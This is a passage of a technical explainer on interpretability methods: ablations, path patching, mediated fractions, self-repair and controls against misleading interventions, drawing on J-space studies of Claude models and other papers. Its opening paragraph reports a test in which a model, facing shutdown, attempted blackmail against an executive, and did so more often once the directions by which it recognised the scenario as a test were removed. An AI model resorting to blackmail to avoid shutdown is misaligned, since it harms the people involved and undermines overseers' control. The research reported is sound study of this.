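A role may fail without the code because it depends on another role's output, not because it reads the code itself. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a test scenario where an AI assistant discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. When they removed 28 J-lens directions for words such as "fictional" and "benchmark", the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

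Both roles, saying that the scenario is a test and deciding what to do, appear to need the code, but the decision might depend on it only through what the model writes. Neel Nanda, another contributor to the commentary, suggests this explanation: removing a word's direction makes the model less likely to write the word, and what the model has written affects what it does next. He still expects removing the code to have some direct effect on the decision, because the model never attempted blackmail with the code intact, even in the runs where it didn't call the scenario a test. Holding the written reasoning fixed while removing the code would separate the direct effect from the effect through writing.

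### Naming a concept and avoiding it

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment with a better-matched pair of roles. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, suggested several tests from human research to Gurnee and colleagues. One was the inclusion/exclusion test, which pits a deliberate choice against an automatic response.

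The model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it. One passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which together imply France. The model then had to either name the concept or give a different member of the same category. The experimenters removed the J-lens direction for the implied concept from either an early group of layers (9–13) or a late group (18–22), both within the band where the J-lens reveals abstract content. These layer numbers seem to refer to the 25 layers that Gurnee and colleagues sampled, which would put the groups at about 38–54% and 75–92% of the model's depth.

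| Direction removed from | Instruction to name the concept | Instruction to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Almost no damage | Failures to avoid it rise about fivefold |
| Late layers | The model says the concept less often | The model says the concept less often |

The experiment falls short of a full double dissociation because only the early removal separates the roles. Task success alone would suggest one, since early removal damages only avoidance and late removal damages only naming. But late removal makes the model less likely to say the word under both instructions. This hurts naming and helps avoidance only because the tasks reward opposite outcomes. The late layers probably carry the intention to output a particular word, as Dehaene and Naccache also conclude, and both tasks use that stage.

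The early result is still useful evidence because the concept, the passage and the set of possible answers are the same for both instructions, so a difference in content can't explain it. The model needs the early code to avoid saying "France", but it can apparently recover France by another path when it has to say it, perhaps by reading the passage again in later layers. If both roles depended on a single early code, removing that code should have damaged both.

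Avoidance may also be the more fragile role, since the passage pushes the model towards "France" and any disturbance might make it write the word. Removing a random direction from the same layers would test this. The size of the effect is hard to judge from a ratio, because a fivefold rise in the failure rate could be from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

A second suggestion by Dehaene and Naccache led to a preliminary result with the same problem. The test used sequences in which the first word determined the last, for example "violin" at the start and "river" at the end, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. A longer gap also makes the task harder, so this single dissociation doesn't show that only the long-gap version uses the J-space.

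### Objections from Dehaene and Naccache

Dehaene and Naccache accept the split between flexible and routine tasks and consider it close to the division between conscious and unconscious processing in people. They have reservations about how closely the J-space resembles the brain's workspace, and several of these reservations also affect what the ablations can show.

The effect of removing J-lens directions depends partly on how many separate ideas they represent. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 directions are active at once, while people can hold only three or four items in working memory. If each direction stood for a separate idea, removing the top ten would leave most of the content in place, and the model might still do a task using what remained. Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many of the directions are facets of the same idea. When Gurnee and colleagues later gave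 the model lists of unrelated words, they found only about six of the words in the J-lens at any time across all layers, and one or two in a single layer. This makes it more plausible that removing ten directions takes out most of the coherent content, although a direction may capture only part of a concept.

Another test is whether two tasks interfere with each other, as they do in people. If two roles draw on one limited store, doing both at once should make each harder. Later analyses found some interference. The model could hold two concepts at once, but its arithmetic got moderately worse when it also had to hold a concept. Such interference suggests a shared resource but doesn't show a shared code, because two separate codes could compete for the same space.

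Another reservation was that the original draft hadn't demonstrated ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of content into the workspace. In reply, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it switched abruptly from one country to the other as the proportions crossed a threshold.

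Damage may not grow in proportion to how much of the code is removed. Later layers could restore a code that an early ablation has weakened (a form of self-repair), while a slightly stronger ablation could destroy it. A role that survives at one strength may fail at the next, so a damage table should include several strengths.

Dehaene and Naccache also point out that what a model reports about its own processing may differ from what it does. In earlier research at Anthropic, a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. Dehaene and Naccache think this dissociation has not been documented well enough for the J-space. If it holds there, the code a model needs to report a result could differ from the one it used to compute it.

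### Necessity and sufficiency rates

A damage table gives the average loss for each role. Two rates describe the same experiments question by question:

necessity rate = questions that removal changes from right to wrong ÷ questions that were right before

sufficiency rate = questions for which inserting the code produces the new content's answer ÷ questions tried

Questions about pictures show why an experimenter should calculate both rates separately for each role. For a photograph of a kangaroo, a direct question asks for the animal's name, and a one-hop question asks for something that depends on the name, such as the continent the animal comes from. If the code is the J-lens direction for "kangaroo", removing it makes the model less likely to say "kangaroo" almost by definition, so a high necessity rate on direct questions means little. A high rate on one-hop questions is better evidence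 that a later computation needs the code. The answer to a one-hop question must not be visible in the picture, though, because a model can count the wheels of a bicycle without recognizing that it is a bicycle.

Huang and Wang edited a set of directions for several related words in image-and-text models, instead of only the direction for a concept's name. The edits could redirect answers to multi-step reasoning questions, and the effects generally grew as they added more directions. Removing more directions should likewise have a larger effect. If the experimenter removes only the name's direction, part of the concept may remain, and the necessity rate will be too low. Removing a large set may also remove unrelated content, so the experimenter should compare it with removing a random set of the same size.

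Gurnee and colleagues measured something close to both rates in Sonnet 4.5. They built a vector for each concept by averaging activations, without using the J-lens. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped concepts along each part separately. In the naming task, the model chose an item from a category, such as sports. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the reasoning task, which used 90 two-hop questions, the new answer had to be the most likely one.

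| What the experimenters swapped | Naming an item | Two-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens word directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6–7% of the concept vector's variance in the naming task and 10–15% in the reasoning task, but swapping it was enough to change most answers. Swapping the remainder also changed some answers, but this could have happened because later layers then wrote the new concept into the J-space. When the J-space part was held at its original values to prevent this, the remainder's effect almost disappeared. Swaps therefore influence both naming and reasoning mainly through the J-space.

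The last row measures whether a swap's effect depends on the J-space, not whether the model's ordinary answer does. The two columns also involve different concepts, so they show that naming and reasoning use the same kind of code, but not that they share one code for the same concept. Testing that would require removing the code for a single concept, such as France, and comparing how much this impairs naming France and looking up its capital.

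## Blocking the route from the code to one role

Removing the France code might make the model fail at both the capital and the language for any of three reasons. Each lookup may use the code directly. The language lookup may instead use "Paris" and fail only because the capital lookup failed first. Or a single later component may read the code and pass its result to both lookups. Removing the code at its source stops everything that depends on it, so both lookups fail in all three cases.

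Blocking a route leaves the code in place and changes only what one later component receives from it. If the capital lookup loses access to the code and the model can still name the language, the language lookup doesn't depend on the capital lookup producing "Paris". Blocking the language lookup's access instead tests whether the capital lookup depends on the language. If each block damages only its own role, the routes separate somewhere after the code. The experimenter adds the blocks to the damage table as extra rows, next to the row for removing the code at its source. The removal test is still necessary because blocking alone can't rule out that each role has its own private copy of the code.

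### Path patching step by step

The simplest block is an attention mask, which forces a head to give no weight to a chosen position. In the color task described earlier, Merullo and colleagues masked the three heads that pass on which object the question is about, so that these heads could not attend from the last position to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the rate for guessing among three colors. When they masked three random heads from the same layers instead, accuracy averaged 49.9%. However, a mask removes everything a head would have copied from the position, not only the code.

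Path patching is more selective. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it to trace which components of GPT-2 small affect the output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths through a network. Their idea is to give every reader its own copy of what it reads. Take a small network in which *f*₁ reads the result of *f*₀, and the output also receives that result directly:

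*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

Four paths lead from the input to the output. With a separate copy of the input for each path, the network becomes

*G* = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

Altering only *x*₃ changes what *f*₁ receives from *f*₀, while the direct contribution of *f*₀ to the output stays the same.

In the France example, suppose that a few attention heads, the "language heads", carry the country to the language lookup. The test then has six steps:

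1. Run the prompt about France's language normally and record the output of every component. These are the clean values.
2. Run it again with the country code set to a neutral value. This gives the total effect of removing the code.
3. Compute what the language heads would output if they received the neutral code while every other component kept its clean value. Holding the others fixed stops the change from reaching the heads by a detour.
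4. Run the original prompt once more with these new head outputs inserted, and let the later components respond. This cuts the route.
5. Cut the same heads' access to the code on the capital, continent, currency and host prompts, and measure every role.
6. Restore the route: remove the code as in step 2, but hold the language heads at their clean outputs.

The restoration in step 6 is informative because the code is missing everywhere else in the run. Putting the clean outputs back into an otherwise clean run would change nothing. If the restoration lets the model name the language again, the language heads carry enough of the code for that role.

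Experimenters don't always hold everything else fixed in step 3. Merullo and colleagues let the feedforward blocks recompute, so a change could still reach a head through one of those blocks. An effect that they attribute to a direct route between two heads may therefore include some influence that passed through feedforward blocks.

### The mediated fraction

The results of steps 2 and 6 show how much of the code's effect on a role passes through a route:

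mediated fraction = (total effect − effect with the route blocked) / total effect

"Blocked" here means that the removal can't act through the route, because the heads keep their clean outputs. A suitable measure of effect is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. With invented numbers for the language heads:

| Role | Total effect of removing the code | Effect with the language heads held clean | Mediated fraction |
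|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8.0 | 1.6 | (8.0 − 1.6) / 8.0 = 0.80 |
| Capital | 10.0 | 9.5 | (10.0 − 9.5) / 10.0 = 0.05 |

The language heads carry 80% of the effect on the language role and 5% of the effect on the capital role. If another set of heads showed the opposite pattern, the two roles would receive the same code through largely separate routes.

The fraction means little when the total effect is small. If removing the code lowers the host role's score by 0.2 and holding the heads clean reduces this to 0.1, the fraction is 0.5, but both numbers may be noise. The fraction is negative when the heads partly offset the damage and holding them clean makes the removal more harmful. For example, if the effect rises from 8.0 to 10.0, the fraction is −0.25.

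Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a closely related measure, the proportion explained. They give the original input to the routes that a hypothesis treats as important and an altered input to all the others. To get the score, they divide the average remaining change by the average change when every route gets the altered input, then subtract the result from one. For a hypothesis with a single route, this is the mediated fraction averaged over many prompts. They average the sizes of the changes, ignoring sign, so that a rise on one prompt can't cancel a fall on another.

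Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that a poor hypothesis can score near 100% if the measure is the loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answer. Suppose that the model normally names the right continent with a loss near 0, and that the altered input raises the loss to 10. If keeping the proposed route clean brings the loss down to 1.2, the proportion explained is 88%. But assigning equal probability to four continents would give a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, so the route does little better than guessing. With 1.39 as the baseline instead of 10, the proportion explained is only 14%. They suggest a baseline of this kind for models that are usually confident and correct.

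### Finding the components that might read the code

Before blocking a route, the experimenter needs a list of components that might use the code. *Interpretability in the Wild* works backwards from the output, first finding the components with the largest direct effect on the answer, then the components that most affect those, and so on until it reaches the code.

The model's weights offer a quicker but less certain guide. A component responds most strongly to directions that match its input weights. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into each feedforward block and compared the size of the output with what random directions typically produce. In the middle layers, J-lens directions produced outputs up to about ten times as large. Directions that individual neurons had written one layer earlier produced outputs no larger than random ones did.

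They also examined the input weights of individual neurons using a sparse autoencoder, a method that learns a large set of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. They sorted the directions into six groups of 2,000 by how closely each aligned with the J-space, then found the direction that best matched each neuron. If alignment made no difference, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early part of the J-space's range of layers, the most closely aligned group contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the least aligned group for 6%.

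This is evidence that many neurons can read J-space content in general. It doesn't show that many neurons can read "France", since one neuron's best match may be a country and another's an animal. To support a claim about one code, the experimenter has to count the neurons that match that code's direction.

Even a close match between a component's input weights and the code shows only that the component could use the code. For example, some neurons output zero unless their total input is positive. If the France code contributes +2 to such a neuron's input and the rest of the activation contributes −6, the total is −4 with the code and −6 without it, so the neuron outputs zero either way. Likewise, an attention head with well-matched weights may give no attention to the position that holds the code. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a feedforward block's response can depend on what else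 is in the activation. They also note that the matches are noisy, because the residual stream has more feature directions than dimensions and some overlap is unavoidable.

Besides examining the weights of attention heads, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the 1% of middle-layer heads that looked best suited to copying J-lens directions from one position to another. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they zeroed random heads from the same layers. When the model had to report a concept that the researchers had inserted into its activations, zeroing the selected heads reduced its success rate from 54% to 9%, while zeroing random heads didn't lower it. In ordinary text, zeroing the selected heads changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

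These heads carry J-space content that the model uses, but they could be a poor place to block a route, because a head that carries France to the answer position may do so for every question. Blocking it would then damage every role, just as removing the code does. The experimenter has to look for components that read the code after any part of the route that the roles share.

### Blocking the way into the code

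The same method can test how content reaches a code. In the two-hop experiment from the previous section, swaps along the J-space part of the concept vector succeeded in 61% of cases, and swaps along the remainder succeeded in 28%. When Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swaps along the remainder with the concept's J-space coordinates clamped to their normal values, the success rate fell to 6%.

Measured by success rates, (28 − 6) / 28, or 79%, of the remainder's effect therefore passes through the J-space. A direction outside the proposed code that can change a role's answer may likewise be an earlier stage that feeds the shared code, rather than a second copy. Clamping the shared code while changing the other direction distinguishes the two cases.

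The clamp keeps the original concept in the J-space at full strength. If the remainder now favors France while the J-space still favors China, the model may still give the original answer even if the remainder has a weak route of its own. Holding the coordinates at neutral values would remove this competition. The last 6% could come either from a route that avoids the J-space or from words that the clamp didn't cover, since it held only the concept's name and the words in its decomposition.

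### Bracket sequences

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied a task in which the correct route is known. In a sequence such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences with 20 to 40 types of bracket. Accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart was 98% or higher.

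In the second layer, each closing bracket directed at least about 98% of its attention to its matching opening bracket. When the experimenters masked that connection in four models trained on harder versions of the task, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Masking a random connection instead lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

Linear probes could also read two other quantities from the residual stream: the depth, which is the number of brackets currently open, and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the depth direction had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions. Removing an eight-dimensional distance subspace lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing eight random dimensions lowered it by 48.5. So the model didn't seem to need either quantity. The evidence is weaker for distance, because the distance probe's predictions correlated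 with the true distances at only 0.35 and were less accurate than always guessing the average.

Sharma and colleagues got a different result when they removed the probe's directions only from the queries and keys in the second layer, not from the residual stream. An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. Removing eight dimensions reduced attention to the matching bracket by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing 32 reduced it by 0.89. They conclude that the attention head probably uses these directions to find the right bracket.

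The two results may differ because of where the directions were removed. The probes read the output of the last layer. If the experimenters also removed the directions there, the head had already found the bracket, so the removal could not affect the route. The first result would then apply only to the last layer. For the queries and keys, Sharma and colleagues compare the effect of removal with the weak effect of removal from the residual stream, but not with the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys. That control is needed because removing any eight of the 64 dimensions might disturb the attention considerably.

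### Base digits

A route can also pass through a position that holds rich information and carry only a small part of it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. The model receives a number *N* up to 999, a base *B* from 2 to 30 and a digit position *D*, and must output

⌊*N*/*B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 0, the answer is 15. The models averaged 99.8% accuracy on combinations of number and base that they hadn't seen in training.

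The formula suggests that a model might compute *B*ᴰ first and then *N*/*B*ᴰ. Linear probes at the token for *D* explained essentially all of the variance in *B*ᴰ and 96% of the variance in *N*/*B*ᴰ. But probes could also recover many of these quantities from untrained networks, in some cases almost as well, so a good probe result didn't show that the model had learned to compute them.

Darade and Thorat then blocked the route from the *D* token to the positions that produce the answer, by masking attention in some of the layers:

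| Layers with the route masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First | 99.8% |
| First two | 73.1% |
| First three | 55.9% |
| Last six | 99.8% |
| Last eight | 91.0% |
| Last nine | 35.1% |
| All ten | 32.1% |

The model needs this route, especially in the second layer. To find out what the route carries, the experimenters replaced only the vectors that the answer positions received from the *D* token, using the corresponding vectors from a donor prompt in every layer. They left the activations at the *D* token unchanged. Each prompt had three donors, one differing from it only in *N*, one only in *B* and one only in *D*. If the route carried *N*/*B*ᴰ, all three donors should have changed the answer. Instead, the model kept its original answer in 100% of cases when the donor had a different *N* or *B*, and gave the donor's answer in 99.8% of cases when the donor had a different *D*.

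The route therefore controls the answer through *D* alone, although a probe at its starting point can read *N*/*B*ᴰ almost perfectly. A search for a smaller set of attention routes that preserves the behavior gave a consistent result. The models kept 93.4% accuracy with about 20% of the possible connections, counting each layer separately, and *N*, *B* and *D* reached the answer positions by mostly separate paths. Darade and Thorat point out that the search finds one sufficient set of routes and that others may also work. They also didn't work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, so the model may still carry out the division there.

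The same choice of donors would suit the France test. France also won the men's World Cup in 1998, as host, so a donor clue about that tournament changes the year and the host but not the winner. If patching the route to the language lookup from this donor changes nothing, while patching it from a clue about Japan's victory changes the answer to "Japanese", the route carries information about the winner, not the tournament.

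### Parallel routes

When two routes carry the same code to a role, cutting either one may do no damage, and the role appears not to depend on the code. The way to find out is to cut both at once. Restoring the routes one at a time after removing the code gives further evidence. If either route is enough by itself, restoring one of them rescues the role:

| | Cut route A | Cut route B | Cut both | Remove the code, restore A only | Remove the code, restore B only |
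|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough | Works | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| The role needs both routes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the first row, the mediated fraction is 1 for each route, so the two fractions add up to 2. In the second row, both fractions are 0, even though cutting either route makes the computation fail. The fractions for separate routes therefore need not add up to 1, and the experimenter should report the effect of cutting each route alongside its mediated fraction.

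Sharma and colleagues found such a case when they trained the same small architecture to make a verb agree with its subject. In three of four training runs, masking the connection from the verb back to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to about chance. In the fourth run, that mask wasn't enough because some of the information traveled through the first layer. Accuracy collapsed again when they masked the connection in both layers. An experimenter who had trained only the fourth model and tested only the second layer could have concluded that the model doesn't attend to the subject.

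The base-digit results partly show the same effect. Masking the first two layers caused a drop of 27 percentage points, and masking the last eight caused a drop of 9. Masking all ten caused a drop of 68, compared with 36 for the two separate drops combined. Much of the dependence on *D* appears only when both groups of layers are blocked, because each group can partly replace the other. The test with donors that differ in *N* has a similar limit, because the true *N* still reached the answer positions by its own route and could have outweighed a weaker signal about *N* from the *D* token.

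Known routes can also account for only part of an effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying the next word. The account gives each of the head's three inputs (query, key and value) one short route. In a two-layer model, these routes together explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect. A revised account, which mainly added routes that carry the same words through other heads in the first layer, explained 48.6%.

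Testing every combination of routes quickly becomes impractical, since ten routes have 1,023 combinations. A workable substitute is to use cumulative masks, as in the base-digit study, blocking the routes one after another from the first layer onwards, then again from the last layer backwards. Blocking many connections may damage the model regardless of what they carry, so joint blocks need their own control, such as blocking the same number of random connections in the same layers.

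A role may keep working even when the experimenter blocks every known route from the code at once. Removing the code at its source can help explain why. If the role then fails, it depends on the code through a route the experimenter hasn't found. If it still works, it probably has its own copy, unless later layers have rebuilt the code from the prompt.

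## Controls against false evidence of reuse

Later layers can hide a role's dependence on a code by rebuilding the code after an intervention. Other side effects of an intervention make a model with separate copies look as if it had one shared code. An experimenter can detect most of these errors by including the right comparison.

### An inserted code that already contains the answer

Replacing the direction for France with the one for Japan can change the model's answer about the capital without any lookup if the direction for Japan also contains some "Tokyo". Codes fitted on prompts about capitals have the same problem. Testing several roles, such as capital, language and currency, doesn't fully solve it, because the direction could contain a little of "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "yen", and each question could bring out the word that fits it.

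In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues swapped intermediate steps that the model never writes. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to infer a spider before answering "8". Replacing spider with ant at this step changed the answer to "6". They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The expected new answer became the most likely next word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

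If the ant direction worked only because it contained some "6", swapping it in should take effect at the same depth as directly swapping "8" for "6". The experimenters made both kinds of swap in different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate (here, the animal) took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

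The comparison has two weaknesses. It relies on a median difference, so on some prompts inserting the intermediate may also have inserted the answer. The comparison also assumes that the J-lens finds a good direction for "6" in the earlier layers. If the lens captures digits poorly there, inserting "6" directly would fail in those layers even if the ant direction contained the answer in some other form.

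A more direct control removes the answer from the edit. Write *δ* for the change that the swap makes to the activation, and let the columns of *A* be the directions for the old and new answers. Then

*δ*′ = *δ* − *AA*⁺*δ*

is the part of the change at right angles to both answers, where *A*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *A*. If the edit *δ*′ still turns "8" into "6", those two answer directions can't explain the result. Removing part of an edit also weakens it, so the experimenter should compare *δ*′ with an edit that has lost the directions of two unrelated words.

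Another safeguard is to check whether words other than the inserted one change. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the planned "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". A direct push towards "light" doesn't explain why "coming" became "morning".

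### An edit that works through a dormant pathway

A swap can also change the answer through a part of the network that normally has no influence on it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies a number *x* from input to output. It has three hidden units:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

*y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The output depends on the input only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

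With a base input of 1 and a donor input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the first two units, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the donor's value, even though the third unit, which normally carries the number, is still at 1. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected first unit but changed the output through the dormant second unit.

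This can easily happen in a transformer's feedforward blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block computes a hidden activation of 3,072 numbers and converts it to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues studied this model on the name task described earlier, in which the right answer is the name that the prompt doesn't repeat. The model carries forward information about whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had found that the feedforward block in layer 8 contributes little to this task, but distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction in that block's hidden activation that seemed to represent the order of the names.

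The experimenters measured each swap by the change in the log-odds between the two names. If *L* is the normal value and *L*′ the value after the swap, the score is 1 − *L*′/*L*. A score of 0% means no change, and a score above 100% means that the model on average prefers the other name. They ran the same checks on a direction in the residual stream:

| What the experimenters swapped | In the feedforward block | In the residual stream |
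|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the effect remains under both checks. No part of the residual stream is inert for every later component, so the experimenters kept the part that three name-copying heads can read. In the feedforward block, the effect mostly disappears when the inert part of the direction is removed, and swapping the whole activation even makes the model slightly more confident in the original answer.

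The feedforward result wasn't ordinary overfitting, because the test sentences used different names, objects and places from the training sentences. A search could find a direction with an even stronger effect after the experimenters replaced the block's weights with random ones. Anyone who uses DAS can randomize a component's weights in the same way and repeat the search. If the search still succeeds, its success in the trained component isn't evidence that the component holds the content.

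In the France example, a search inside a feedforward block might find a "country" direction that controls both the capital and the language, even if the block normally passes no country information to either lookup. Searching the residual stream is safer because every update at a token position goes through it, so the normal signal can't bypass an edit there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that inputs naturally cause variation in directions that don't affect later components, so a genuine code will usually lie partly in those directions. A check that removes this inert part could therefore reject a genuine code.

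The paper illustrates this with the same small network. The direction (0, 0, 1) isolates the unit that carries the number, and swapping along it gives the correct output of 5. Removing the direction's inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

The remainder in this calculation has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length one, and they expect this to increase the loss. But in this network, the rescaled direction gives the full output of 5. Rescaling has the same result for the misleading direction, because the network has a single output and so the readable parts of the two directions differ only in length. The small network shows how a dormant pathway works, but it isn't enough to determine whether the check is reliable.

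Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. The feedforward direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a drop in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% in the log-odds without changing anything that matters. The actual effect was larger. The log-odds normally averaged about 3.5 (odds of 33 to 1), and a 46.7% reduction lowers them to about 1.9 (odds of 6 to 1). Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with such an effect would change the answer.

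They also tested factual recall, for example by making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that these directions were found using a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so they might only insert one answer. That is a good reason to discount the factual experiment, but it doesn't affect the comparison in the table. If swapping a subspace works but swapping the whole component has no effect, that difference needs an explanation before anyone treats the subspace as the representation the model normally uses.

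### Self-repair

Removing a code can do little damage because later components change what they do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it to work without them.

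Self-repair shows up when ablating a component lowers the answer's score by less than the component directly contributes to it. If a head directly adds 2.0 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applies this comparison to the heads of Pythia-1B on one million tokens of text. To reduce noise, it measures each head on the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect is largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablation still caused a small loss. A head can therefore contribute a lot in the normal run even if ablating it causes only a small loss.

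*Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a way to find the components responsible. Let *x*(*c*) be the contribution of a later component *c* to the score before the ablation and *y*(*c*) its contribution afterwards. Its share of the repair is

share(*c*) = (*y*(*c*) − *x*(*c*)) / Σ(*y*(*i*) − *x*(*i*))

where the sum runs over all later components *i*. The study ablated the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name into the answer. Two heads accounted for 39% of the repair. These two normally lower the scores of copied names, so when the copying heads are missing they have less to suppress. Repair of this kind doesn't require a second encoding of the name.

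Self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removal, can make a shared code look like separate copies. Suppose that removing the France code directly lowers the score of the right answer by 8 in both the capital and language lookups, and that later components restore 1 for the capital and 7 for the language. The measured losses are then 7 and 1, as if the language lookup had its own copy. To test for self-repair, the experimenter repeats the removal while holding the compensating components at their normal outputs. If the language lookup now fails, it did depend on the France code. Holding the same number of unrelated components fixed shows whether the holding itself causes the failure. A parallel route differs from self-repair because it already carries the code in the normal run, so its contribution needn't change after the removal.

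### Ablations outside the normal range

Zeroing an activation can disrupt later layers as well as remove information. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 6 for France, 4 for Japan and between 4 and 6 for every other country. Setting it to 0 produces a value that later layers never receive on ordinary prompts. The model may then fail at tasks that have nothing to do with countries, which would make several computations appear to depend on the country representation.

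Replacing the value with its average, 5, removes the country and stays within the normal range. But an average can also be unnatural. If the countries lie around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, their average is at the center, where no country is. Another option is to take the value from a randomly chosen prompt, as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* does. That value occurs in practice, but it swaps in another country, so the model may give that country's answer. If a role fails under all three replacements, the failure is less likely to be an artifact of one of them.

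An edit can also push activations outside their normal range by combining values that are each normal on their own. In the copying network, the swap along the misleading direction set the second unit to 2, although that unit is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues found a similar change in GPT-2 small. The feedforward block's output depended only weakly on the order of the names before the swap, but strongly and in the opposite direction afterwards. Plotting edited activations next to unedited ones can reveal such changes.

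The usual control for general damage is a random edit of the same strength, but the result can depend on how the experimenter defines strength. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, compared pairs of edits meant to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". Both edits in a pair used the same features from a sparse autoencoder but calculated their values by different methods. The experimenters rescaled one edit in each pair to match the strength of the other, which served as the reference.

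They defined strength either as the edit's length or as its effect on the whole output, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) ln(*p*(*w*)/*p*′(*w*))

Here *p*(*w*) and *p*′(*w*) are the probabilities of word *w* before and after the edit. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the reference edit produced the donor's answer 175 times. When the second edit had the same length as the reference edit, it failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and succeeded on one where the reference edit had failed. When it had the same effect on the output, every result matched that of the reference edit.

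Matching a random edit to the tested edit by its effect on the output isn't always better than matching by length. The output includes the two answer words, so matching it partly equalizes the effect the experimenter wants to compare. On 24 prompts where the model chose between "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token position gave the closest agreement. For a removal test, it makes sense to report both a random edit of the same length and one with the same effect on the output. The same-length edit may barely disturb the model, in which case comparing against it gives little evidence about whether the damage is specific.

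### Four kinds of evidence about attention heads

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) combines several of these controls in a study of attention heads in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts cover five task families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. Factual questions are an additional control.

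The study asks whether a head's activation carries the requested operation, such as addition, in a form that works in another prompt. An operation is a different kind of content from a country, but evidence about it can mislead in the same ways. Quirke separates four findings:

- **Necessity.** Zeroing the head at every token position lowers the probability of the right answer in one task family more than in the others.
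- **Decodability.** A probe can read the task or the operation from the head's activation.
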